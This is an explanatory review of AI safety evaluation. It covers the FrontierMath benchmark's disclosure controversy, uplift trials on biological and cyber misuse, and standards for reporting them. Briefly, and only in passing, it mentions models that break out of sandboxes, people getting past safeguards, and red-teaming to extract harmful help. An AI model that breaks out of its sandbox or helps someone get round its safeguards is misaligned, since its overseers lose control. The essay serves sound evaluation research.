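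Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and explained that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing who funded the test or that OpenAI could see much of it. He also said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems, and a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. The AI critic Gary Marcus was not satisfied. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes him calling on OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

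Epoch then published a formal statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The statement also changed two parts of Besiroglu's account: the contract had not stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and the held-out set was still unfinished. OpenAI would see the questions for the 50 problems in that set, but Epoch would withhold the solutions. Epoch therefore had no independent way to check OpenAI's 25% score when OpenAI announced it.

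OpenAI staff denied training o3 on the problems or using them to guide its development. Glazer thought the score was genuine, but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Many of the critics on LessWrong worried less about training than about OpenAI using the test to choose between draft models. A competitor that has to ask Epoch for each score can't compare drafts this way nearly as often. One contributing mathematician asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept its promise, even a written one.

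Epoch has since become much more specific in its disclosures. Its launch announcement now includes a conflict-of-interest statement, and its report on GPT-5.4 listed what OpenAI could see. OpenAI had every question and 237 of the solutions for the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. Of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28, and Epoch withheld the other 20 completely.

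This lets Epoch look for signs of an unfair advantage. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. These results are reassuring but imprecise. With only 53 held-out problems on the easier tiers, the 95% interval for the ten-point gap runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the comparison could miss a sizeable advantage. It also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally difficult, which outsiders can't check. And a result for GPT-5.4 doesn't show how OpenAI used the problems when it developed o3.

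### What an inside audit would take

The holder of a hidden test can reply that its own staff and paid reviewers can find these flaws without the public's help. Epoch's correction of FrontierMath supports this, since no outsider found anything close to 147 faulty problems. According to Truong and colleagues, outside testing experts also monitor how the SAT's confidential questions perform.

FrontierMath had expert reviewers and rewards for finding errors from the beginning, but most of its errors still lasted 19 months. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for most of that time, and this didn't lead to an earlier public correction. Giving a few more people access to a test helps only if someone has the time and a reason to check it.

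Checking a test takes considerable time. If two specialists each solved all 200 tasks in the invented test without looking at the key, and each task took four hours, the work would take 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work for one person. Checking a random 30 tasks the same way would take 240 hours. If 20 of the 200 tasks were faulty, this sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one, which would be enough to show that the test needs a full audit. The reviewers would also need the models' answers, because a strong model's repeated disagreement with the key is a good clue to where the errors are. For a classified test, they would need security clearances too, so fewer people could do the work.

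Reviewers also need to be free to report what they find. A reviewer who depends on the holder for the next contract has a reason to soften criticism, and one bound by a confidentiality agreement may be unable to warn anyone if the holder ignores the findings. Bansal and Maini want companies to separate evaluation from the business of training models and to disclose financial ties. A reviewer could report the share of faulty tasks, and whether the faults raise or lower scores, without revealing any questions.

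Finally, the holder has to act on the audit. After correcting FrontierMath, Epoch rescored a selection of earlier models, which did no harm beyond changing some published scores. An evaluator with a pass mark would have to rescore the models it had let through without a review, some of which might already be on sale.

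## What have uplift studies on biological and cyber risk found?

Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key tests only the model, but someone who wants to cause harm must also understand the model's advice and act on it. Uplift studies test this step experimentally. In biology, people with a model have usually written better plans and answered more questions correctly than people without one, but the largest trial in a real laboratory found no clear difference in how many finished the work. In cyber security, very few such experiments are public, and most published figures measure models acting alone.

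### How to set up an uplift study

In a hypothetical study, 100 people with little hacking experience try to break into a simulated network, half of them with help from an AI model. The organisers of such a study first have to decide whether to recruit novices or experts. There are many more novices, but an expert may need only a little help to become dangerous, and a model that helps one group may be useless to the other.

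The organisers then assign people at random to a group with the model or a comparison group without it. If people chose for themselves, the keenest might pick the model and do better for that reason alone. The comparison group normally gets the internet without AI tools, which is harder to arrange now that search engines write AI answers. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally.

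The task in an uplift study has to resemble the harmful one without being harmful, and the time limit has to suit the task. If people get too little time, nearly everyone fails, and the groups with and without the model look alike even if the model helps. Graders should not know which group a piece of work came from, in case their opinion of AI affects the marks they give.

Before they see any data, the organisers also name a primary endpoint, the one result they will use to answer their main question. A study with 20 unrelated measures and no real effect has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one difference passing the usual 5% test of significance. Organisers who register the endpoint publicly can't quietly swap it for whichever measure came out best.

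Researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A study with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could get from the product, while one with them off comes closer to measuring what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them.

### Reading an uplift ratio

In the invented study, 20 of the 50 people with the model broke in (40%), compared with 12 of the 50 without it (24%). The uplift ratio is how many times as often people with the model succeeded, here 40 ÷ 24, or 1.67.

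Some studies report an odds ratio instead, which is always further from 1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this example, the odds are 40/60 with the model and 24/76 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 2.11 for the same results. This can mislead readers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with a model as "4.16× more accurate" than novices without one, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without a model and over 17% with one, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

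A ratio from 100 people also has a wide margin of error. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/20 − 1/50 + 1/12 − 1/50), or about 0.31. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.92 to 3.03. That interval includes both 1, which would mean that the model made no difference, and 3, which would mean that it tripled people's chances. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.38 and 2.01, and the organisers could be fairly confident that the model helps.

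Interpreting the ratio also requires knowing the baseline success rate. A model that raises the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 has the same ratio as one that raises it from 20% to 40%.

### Studies of plans and answers

Most biological uplift studies test only written work, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. An early one, which OpenAI published in January 2024, asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Some had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with the model averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the experts'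 gain was real, it would suggest that people who already know the subject benefit more from a model.

RAND, an American research organisation, also published a study in 2024 that found little difference between people who planned an attack with a model and those who used only the internet. But the participants used public models that repeatedly refused their requests, so the study provides little evidence about the same models without safeguards.

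Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes two Anthropic trials with different results. A 2024 experiment on basic biology procedures found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance. In a 2025 trial, people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. One group had only the internet, and others had Claude models without the usual protections. Those with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer mistakes that the expert graders considered important.

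This trial contributed to Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that includes automatically blocking dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic said it could no longer safely rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education try to build a weapon, though it did not claim to have shown that Opus 4 would let a novice succeed. A written plan is weak evidence that an attacker would go on to build a weapon, since that also takes practical skill, materials and persistence. But a company choosing safeguards before a release can reasonably act on weaker evidence than scientific proof would require.

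The study with the 4.16 odds ratio covered a wider range of computer-based work. In one coding task, novices with models averaged 0.778 out of 1 and those without averaged 0.167. The exception was a test of long written answers on virology, where novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference the researchers treated as a tie. Writing long answers is arguably closer to planning real work than giving short ones, so this result somewhat weakens the study's overall finding.

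People in the study also seem to have got less out of the models than they could have. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the 22% that expert virologists scored on their own. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. Some of those models were probably newer than the ones the novices used, which would explain part of the gap. Some novices may also have replaced a model's correct answer with their own wrong one.

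### The largest laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues' trial is the best public evidence on whether any of this carries over to practical work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people, most of them undergraduates, all with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

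Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Active Site gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

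The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' work together, so the graders couldn't tell who had used a model. The team lowered the standard for the virus task after the trial ended, but before anyone on the analysis side knew which participants were in which group.

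One of the trial's two named funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the companies whose models participants used. Hong and colleagues write that funders advised on some parts of the design but had no authority over it. The public registration and blind grading also make it hard to see how a funder could have influenced the result.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Range or significance |
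|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core tasks, later statistical model | | | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, later statistical model | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

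On the primary endpoint, the group with models did slightly worse. The best evidence that the models helped comes from growing cells, where that group also succeeded about six days sooner. The P value for this task, meaning the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models had no effect, was 0.025, which would usually count as significant. But the team used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the models' favour, and a two-sided test would roughly double the figure. The calculation also leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. With four separate tasks and no real effect, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one would reach 0.025 by luck.

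Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the group with models than of the group without them completed every step except the last one in assembling DNA. These 21 results depend on one another, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. But the pattern is consistent with the models helping people start and get further, even if few of them finished.

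### Why the result fits both no effect and a large one

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. If one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer without, the success rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and the ratio of the two rates would have risen from 0.79 to 1.23. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The interval for the ratio is therefore wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that interval covers rates from 1.6% to 17.3% for the group with models, or between one and 13 successes among 77 people.

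The team had expected far more successes. It planned the trial around rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to a rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%. It would therefore probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate. A trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size with a two-sided test.

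The later statistical model combined the same data from all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant ability, to predict the effect on a similar task that nobody in the trial had tried. Its central estimate of the ratio was 1.42. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

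If 20 out of 100 novices can complete a task with the internet, the central estimate implies that about 28 could do it with a model, with an interval from 15 to 52. The trial found no significant effect, but it didn't rule out that a model more than doubles the success rate. It therefore didn't show that models don't help, or that they raise the success rate by 42%. The estimate is also less reliable than a primary endpoint because the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

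Small improvements could also compound over a longer project. If a model multiplied the chance of success at each of three independent steps by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or almost 2.9. This effect should have appeared in the trial's primary endpoint but didn't, although the trial was too small to rule it out.

### Why the models didn't help more

One common explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by eye. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits this explanation. But growing cells, the task experts expected to depend most on such skills, was much easier than they had predicted.

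The models also gave wrong advice. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task the models often gave them incorrect sequences and told them to order the wrong materials. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later analyzed the transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire.

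The explanation affects how much newer models can be expected to help. A better model could help novices immediately by giving them correct sequences, but it would help less with someone's inability to keep a sample sterile.

The trial may also have underestimated the models because participants used them badly. In a post by one of the trial's authors, METR (2026) argues that such trials measure users' skill as well as the model's ability, and that many people are slow to learn to use AI well. For example, 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells, so if poor use was the problem, more use alone apparently did not fix it.

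Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the steps as separate tasks instead of carrying their own product from one to the next. So even a larger effect wouldn't have shown that novices could do the whole job on their own.

These findings all concern models from mid-2025. METR counted four new leading models released during the trial, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. METR says the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. No laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have been published for a model from 2026.

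### What the newest system cards report on biology

The later uplift trials come mostly from developers and test written work by experts. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two, one on writing a virology protocol and one on planning for a catastrophic biological scenario. Biologists with doctorates and access to a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, about 1.7 times the 0.37 average for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant. In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5, experts did 1.97 times as well with the model as without it.

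*Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, lists an average of 4.3 critical failures per participant with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Participants made more of these serious mistakes with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so either the newer model was worse at this task or a difference of one mistake could be due to chance. No participant produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, the graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

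Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. The CB-2 judgement is therefore about expert ability, so the trials with novices have little bearing on it.

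The next release was Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An ordinary Fable user would therefore not get whatever uplift experts get from Mythos, unless the user bypassed the safeguards.

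Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. The blogger thezvi quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the graders' estimate implies a speed-up of about 7.5 times.

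That is much larger than any ratio from the controlled trials, but the quoted passages mention no group that did the task without the model, so the 15 days are an opinion about what would have happened. Hong and colleagues' trial gives two reasons to be wary of such opinions. Forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate on the core tasks. And between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. Two days with Mythos 5.2 may not be long enough for users to lose confidence in the same way.

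Graders have not yet given any report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis, but overestimated how new its ideas were and often made errors of judgement. It again concluded that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. thezvi agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed its mind.

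According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. The biology results in OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 and Google's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro rely heavily on comparisons between a model working alone and human experts. These are benchmark results, which can differ greatly from uplift, as the Active Site trial showed using models chosen because they did well on biology benchmarks.

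### Cyber attacks with and without a model

Controlled trials of attackers are rare. Meta included one in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a collection of security tests for its Llama 3 models. Novices and experienced hackers first attacked a practice target using only the internet, then attacked a different one using both the internet and a language model. Meta compared how quickly they got through the phases of each attack.

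Meta's trial found that using the model made no significant difference for novices (P = 0.34) or experts (P = 0.75). The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model, and no novice finished the fourth phase with or without it. Everyone used the model second, so practice could have improved their results or tiredness could have worsened them, and one target could have been harder than the other. Meta's researchers wrote that they could draw no sound conclusion about the cause. They could have avoided part of the problem by giving a random half of the participants the model first. The model is also more than two years old, so the trial is weak evidence about today's risk.

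*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied defenders instead. Its 58 participants looked for phishing emails or signs of an intrusion. With a model's help, they raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. So models can help non-experts with some security work. But recognising a phishing email is very different from breaking into a network, and only 24 participants worked on intrusions.

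Most of the published cyber evidence comes from tests of models acting alone rather than from uplift studies. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, places models in simulated company networks and records how far they get. Epoch AI combined the scores of many models on cyber benchmarks into one index and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

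However, such tests are more useful in cyber security than in biology. A model can't do lab work itself, so in most cases biological harm still depends on what a person can do with its advice. A model with access to a computer can carry out an attack itself. If it can attack a whole network without help, a novice may need to do little more than ask, and a trial comparing novices would probably just confirm that. The lack of trials matters more where a model can do only part of the job. A skilled attacker might use it to finish in a day what used to take a month, while a novice could get stuck at the first step the model can't do.

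Anthropic's latest results are also of this kind. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 software flaws in an Anthropic benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. All the flaws had already been published, so contamination could have raised both scores. On ExploitGym, where a model has to turn flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, though some of the 869 are impossible. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its second cyber tier. A model at that tier would run whole operations on its own, using new attack methods and adapting to stay inside a system. Anthropic had reached a similar view of Opus 5.5 in September, when it saw no sign that the model could develop new offensive capabilities.

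The closest evidence of uplift from a current model comes from defenders at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws across the company's scans, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mozilla compared the two models in real use and had no comparison team working without a model. Grinstead was also speaking as an Anthropic partner in support of a product launch.

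## Do published uplift studies give the public enough to go on?

Someone could accept that hidden tests contain mistakes and still think that their secrecy does little harm, because uplift studies give the public better evidence anyway. The argument goes like this:

1. The public needs to know whether a model makes an attack more likely, not what the test questions are.
2. Uplift studies answer that more directly than benchmarks.
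3. AI companies report their uplift studies in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.
4. So hiding the content of benchmarks costs the public little.

The first two premises are mostly right for biology, but the third isn't. An uplift study has its own tasks and grading rubric, and companies hide those for much the same reasons they hide benchmark questions.

### What the public needs to know

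Learning that novices succeed twice as often with a model as without one would help a legislator decide whether to regulate AI far more than reading hundreds of virology questions would. But most legislators can't tell whether the experiment behind such a figure was any good, and have to rely on specialists who can. Partly for this reason, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, want companies to publish thorough reports, so that governments and outside experts can avoid both too much caution and too little. Most people can do without the details of a test as long as some independent specialists have them.

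The case for preferring uplift studies is strongest when models do well on benchmarks. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg point out that a low score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret. By then, models had come close to the top score on most public biology benchmarks. When scores are this high, an experiment with people can show whether the model's knowledge is of any use to a beginner.

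But people who have run uplift studies have doubts about the kind that companies usually report. Many of those McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought a written task, such as planning an attack on paper, was a very poor substitute for the real task. The participants may also be unlike real attackers. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, and if a company uses its own employees or people with security clearances, they may know more than most attackers would.

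Ho and Berg add that company trials hardly test hands-on laboratory skill or access to a suitable laboratory, two obstacles that sceptics stress. They suspect that sceptics overrate hands-on skill, because expert virologists don't treat it as much more important than other obstacles. Still, a company that reports only a written trial hasn't answered the sceptics on either point.

### Two standards for a public report

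The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information from a biological evaluation by who should see it. The public gets the research question, an outline of the method, a description of any human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations, including whether it had enough participants to detect an effect. In most cases the public also gets the names of the models.

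Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, also get the detailed methods and interpretation of results, and the full threat model (who might attack and how). Training data, private question sets and specific weaknesses in a model stay with the developer and a few others who need them, such as national-security officials. These recommendations came out of discussions among the Forum's member companies, and the Forum calls them preliminary.

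Under the tiers, the public would get the results of uplift studies without the means to check them. The Forum thinks that most public benchmarks benefit from open discussion of their methods, but that the detailed methods of uplift studies should be shared only within trusted networks or kept private. A reader could learn that 50 undergraduates with a model scored 20 points higher than 50 without one, but not how closely the task resembled a real attack or which mistakes the graders treated as serious.

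According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, since a study that finds a model harmless is less useful to an attacker, and outsiders most need to check reassuring claims. But if a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. The public could therefore learn less about models as they become more dangerous.

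McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard, STREAM, under which companies would report more. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies, and chose 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. A company has to explain what kind of attacker and attack each test covers, how the evaluators built and graded it, how they got the best performance out of the model, what the model scored and how that compares with human experts. It also has to state what it concluded, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and whether it had registered this in advance.

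A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting its minimum and nothing otherwise. Companies don't lose points for leaving out dangerous details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. But the points measure only how well a company describes its tests, so a careful account of a useless experiment could get full marks.

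STREAM's criteria cover only benchmarks. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues give preliminary advice based on their interviews. They want researchers to describe how they chose the task, how they recruited participants, what AI training the participants had, whether the model's safeguards were on and what kept the comparison group from using AI. They suggest *Consort*, the reporting standard for medical trials, as one of the templates to follow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites both Consort and STREAM.

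| Information | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Public, without hazardous details | Required, without hazardous details |
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks only | Type of attacker, route of misuse and ability of concern |
| Ways of getting the best out of the model | Trusted networks | Public, though an independent body can vouch for sensitive details |
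| Main scores | Public | Public, with margins of error and the number of runs |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | No recommendation | Required |
| Detailed methods of uplift studies | Trusted networks, or private | As much as is feasible and safe (advice only) |

### How company reports measure up

Reed and colleagues, all of whom had helped write STREAM, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting separately and the group settled any disagreements. The companies could comment before the grades became final. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

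Each of 16 criteria was at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, but no single test was reported nearly that fully. Anthropic at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and Google no more than 5 of 19. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. With half a point for each criterion met only in part, OpenAI's 11 of 20 could mean a score anywhere from 28% to 55%. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion, so all three failed.

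None of the companies published an example question, a full account of how it drew out its model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion. All three reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed. They did not score uplift studies, so the low marks are evidence about how companies report benchmarks.

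Few companies had an uplift study to report in the first place. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. (OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and Meta's of Llama 3 presumably concerned models that were too old to count.)

The table below applies STREAM's main questions to that Anthropic trial in the Claude Opus 4 system card and to the two research exercises in the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The Mythos column is based on the passages that the blogger thezvi quoted.

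| Question | Claude Opus 4: planning to obtain a bioweapon | Claude Mythos 5.2: research exercises |
|---|---|---|
| How many people took part? | 8–10 in each group | 16 in each exercise |
| What was the comparison? | People with only the internet | Graders' estimate of the time needed without the model |
| Who graded the work, and how? | Deloitte, with a detailed rubric | Graders, who rated feasibility out of 10 |
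| Were safeguards off? | Yes | Participants used Mythos, which lacks Fable's strong safeguards |
| What was the threshold? | Five times the internet baseline | CB-2, meaning help with making new weapons |
| What was missing? | The rubric and the range of possible scores | A result that would have meant CB-2, according to thezvi |

When groups are as small as those in the Opus 4 trial, readers need to know how much individual scores varied. If the scores in each group had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of nine people would have a margin of error of about 20 points. A model that raised the average from 25% to 45% would then be hard to distinguish from one that had no effect.

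The threshold in that trial is also puzzling. Anthropic would have considered a fivefold uplift over an internet baseline of 25% a "significant additional risk", but Ho and Berg point out that five times 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift is fourfold, so no model could reach the threshold. The scale may go above 100%, but Anthropic didn't give its range.

The Mythos 5.2 results rest on graders' opinions, but they are more relevant to the decision that matters now. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had not reached CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than those on previous models. When a model is that close to the threshold, a conclusion is of little use to readers unless they know what result would have reversed it.

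### Is danger the reason for the gaps?

Ho and Berg looked at what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently released nothing about whether they tested for it. Readers could interpret the other four companies' scores on publicly described benchmarks, but could do little more than take the company's word for most of the other evaluations.

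Ho and Berg accept that companies have to hide some of this information, because a grading rubric for a weapons plan could help someone write a better plan. But they doubt that danger explains every omission. Companies also leave out the range of a score, such as 0 to 100, which would be of no use to an attacker. They leave out how they drew out a model's abilities, and who did the red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful help from a model.

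Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro contains a clearer example. Google compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores already published by other researchers, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model. Omitting figures that were already public can't have protected anyone, and Google's chart alone would have shown readers that Gemini had improved, but not that it now scored at the level of an expert.

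The omissions may have less sinister causes than concealment. Report writers work to tight commercial schedules and may not have thought to include everything listed in STREAM. Some of the missing information, such as the best ways to prompt a model, is commercially valuable. But Ho and Berg also note that a company has an incentive to test or report too little if a worrying result would mean extra safeguards and delay. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to a given omission, though many of the gaps would take only a sentence or two to fill.

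The Active Site laboratory trial shows how much an uplift study can disclose, including the number of people who broke the rules. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, although the Forum's own tiers would keep the detailed methods of such studies from the public. Comparing the trial with Anthropic's study is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Active Site's participants produced a harmless virus, while Anthropic's wrote plans for obtaining a real weapon. A company has good reason to keep such plans and much of the rubric private, but it could still publish the number of points available and the spread of scores.

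Despite these gaps, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution. The gaps matter more when a company uses a trial to reassure people.

### What else goes into a release decision

Even a fully reported uplift study would be only part of the evidence behind a release. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a company that raises a model's risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions:

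- it beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks
- it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points
- testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time
- internal tests find a major increase in the threat in four or more scenarios
- more than half of a panel of experts think it needs stronger safeguards.

If the company published an uplift study showing an improvement of 12 points, readers would know that the model had not met the second condition, but it could still have met the other four. Readers would need the benchmark scores and some reason to trust them to tell whether the company had followed its own rule.

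Real decisions draw on a similar mixture. The table of contents in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists ten entries under biological risk results, one of which is an uplift trial. In the reports that Ho and Berg examined, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Different kinds of evidence can also conflict. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long written virology tasks, both above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. But when participants in the uplift trial were asked to write a virology protocol, none produced a complete one. The written tasks may have been too easy, or the participants may have made poor use of a capable model. A specialist would want to see the tasks before choosing between these explanations, so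 hiding them makes these results harder for outsiders to interpret, even though the company also ran an uplift study.

Companies also choose which results to publish. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro was full of tests that Google said it had learned from but gave no results for. He found several cases of this in Anthropic's much longer card. To deal with this, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators disclose how they handle unreported evaluations and whether they tested earlier versions of a model without publishing the scores.

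Selective publication is a particular problem for small trials. The Active Site trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a company ran three independent trials with the same power on a model that did double the odds, it would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.36³) of getting at least one result with no significant difference. It could publish only that one. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but a reader who sees a single trial can't rule it out unless the company registered its trials in advance.

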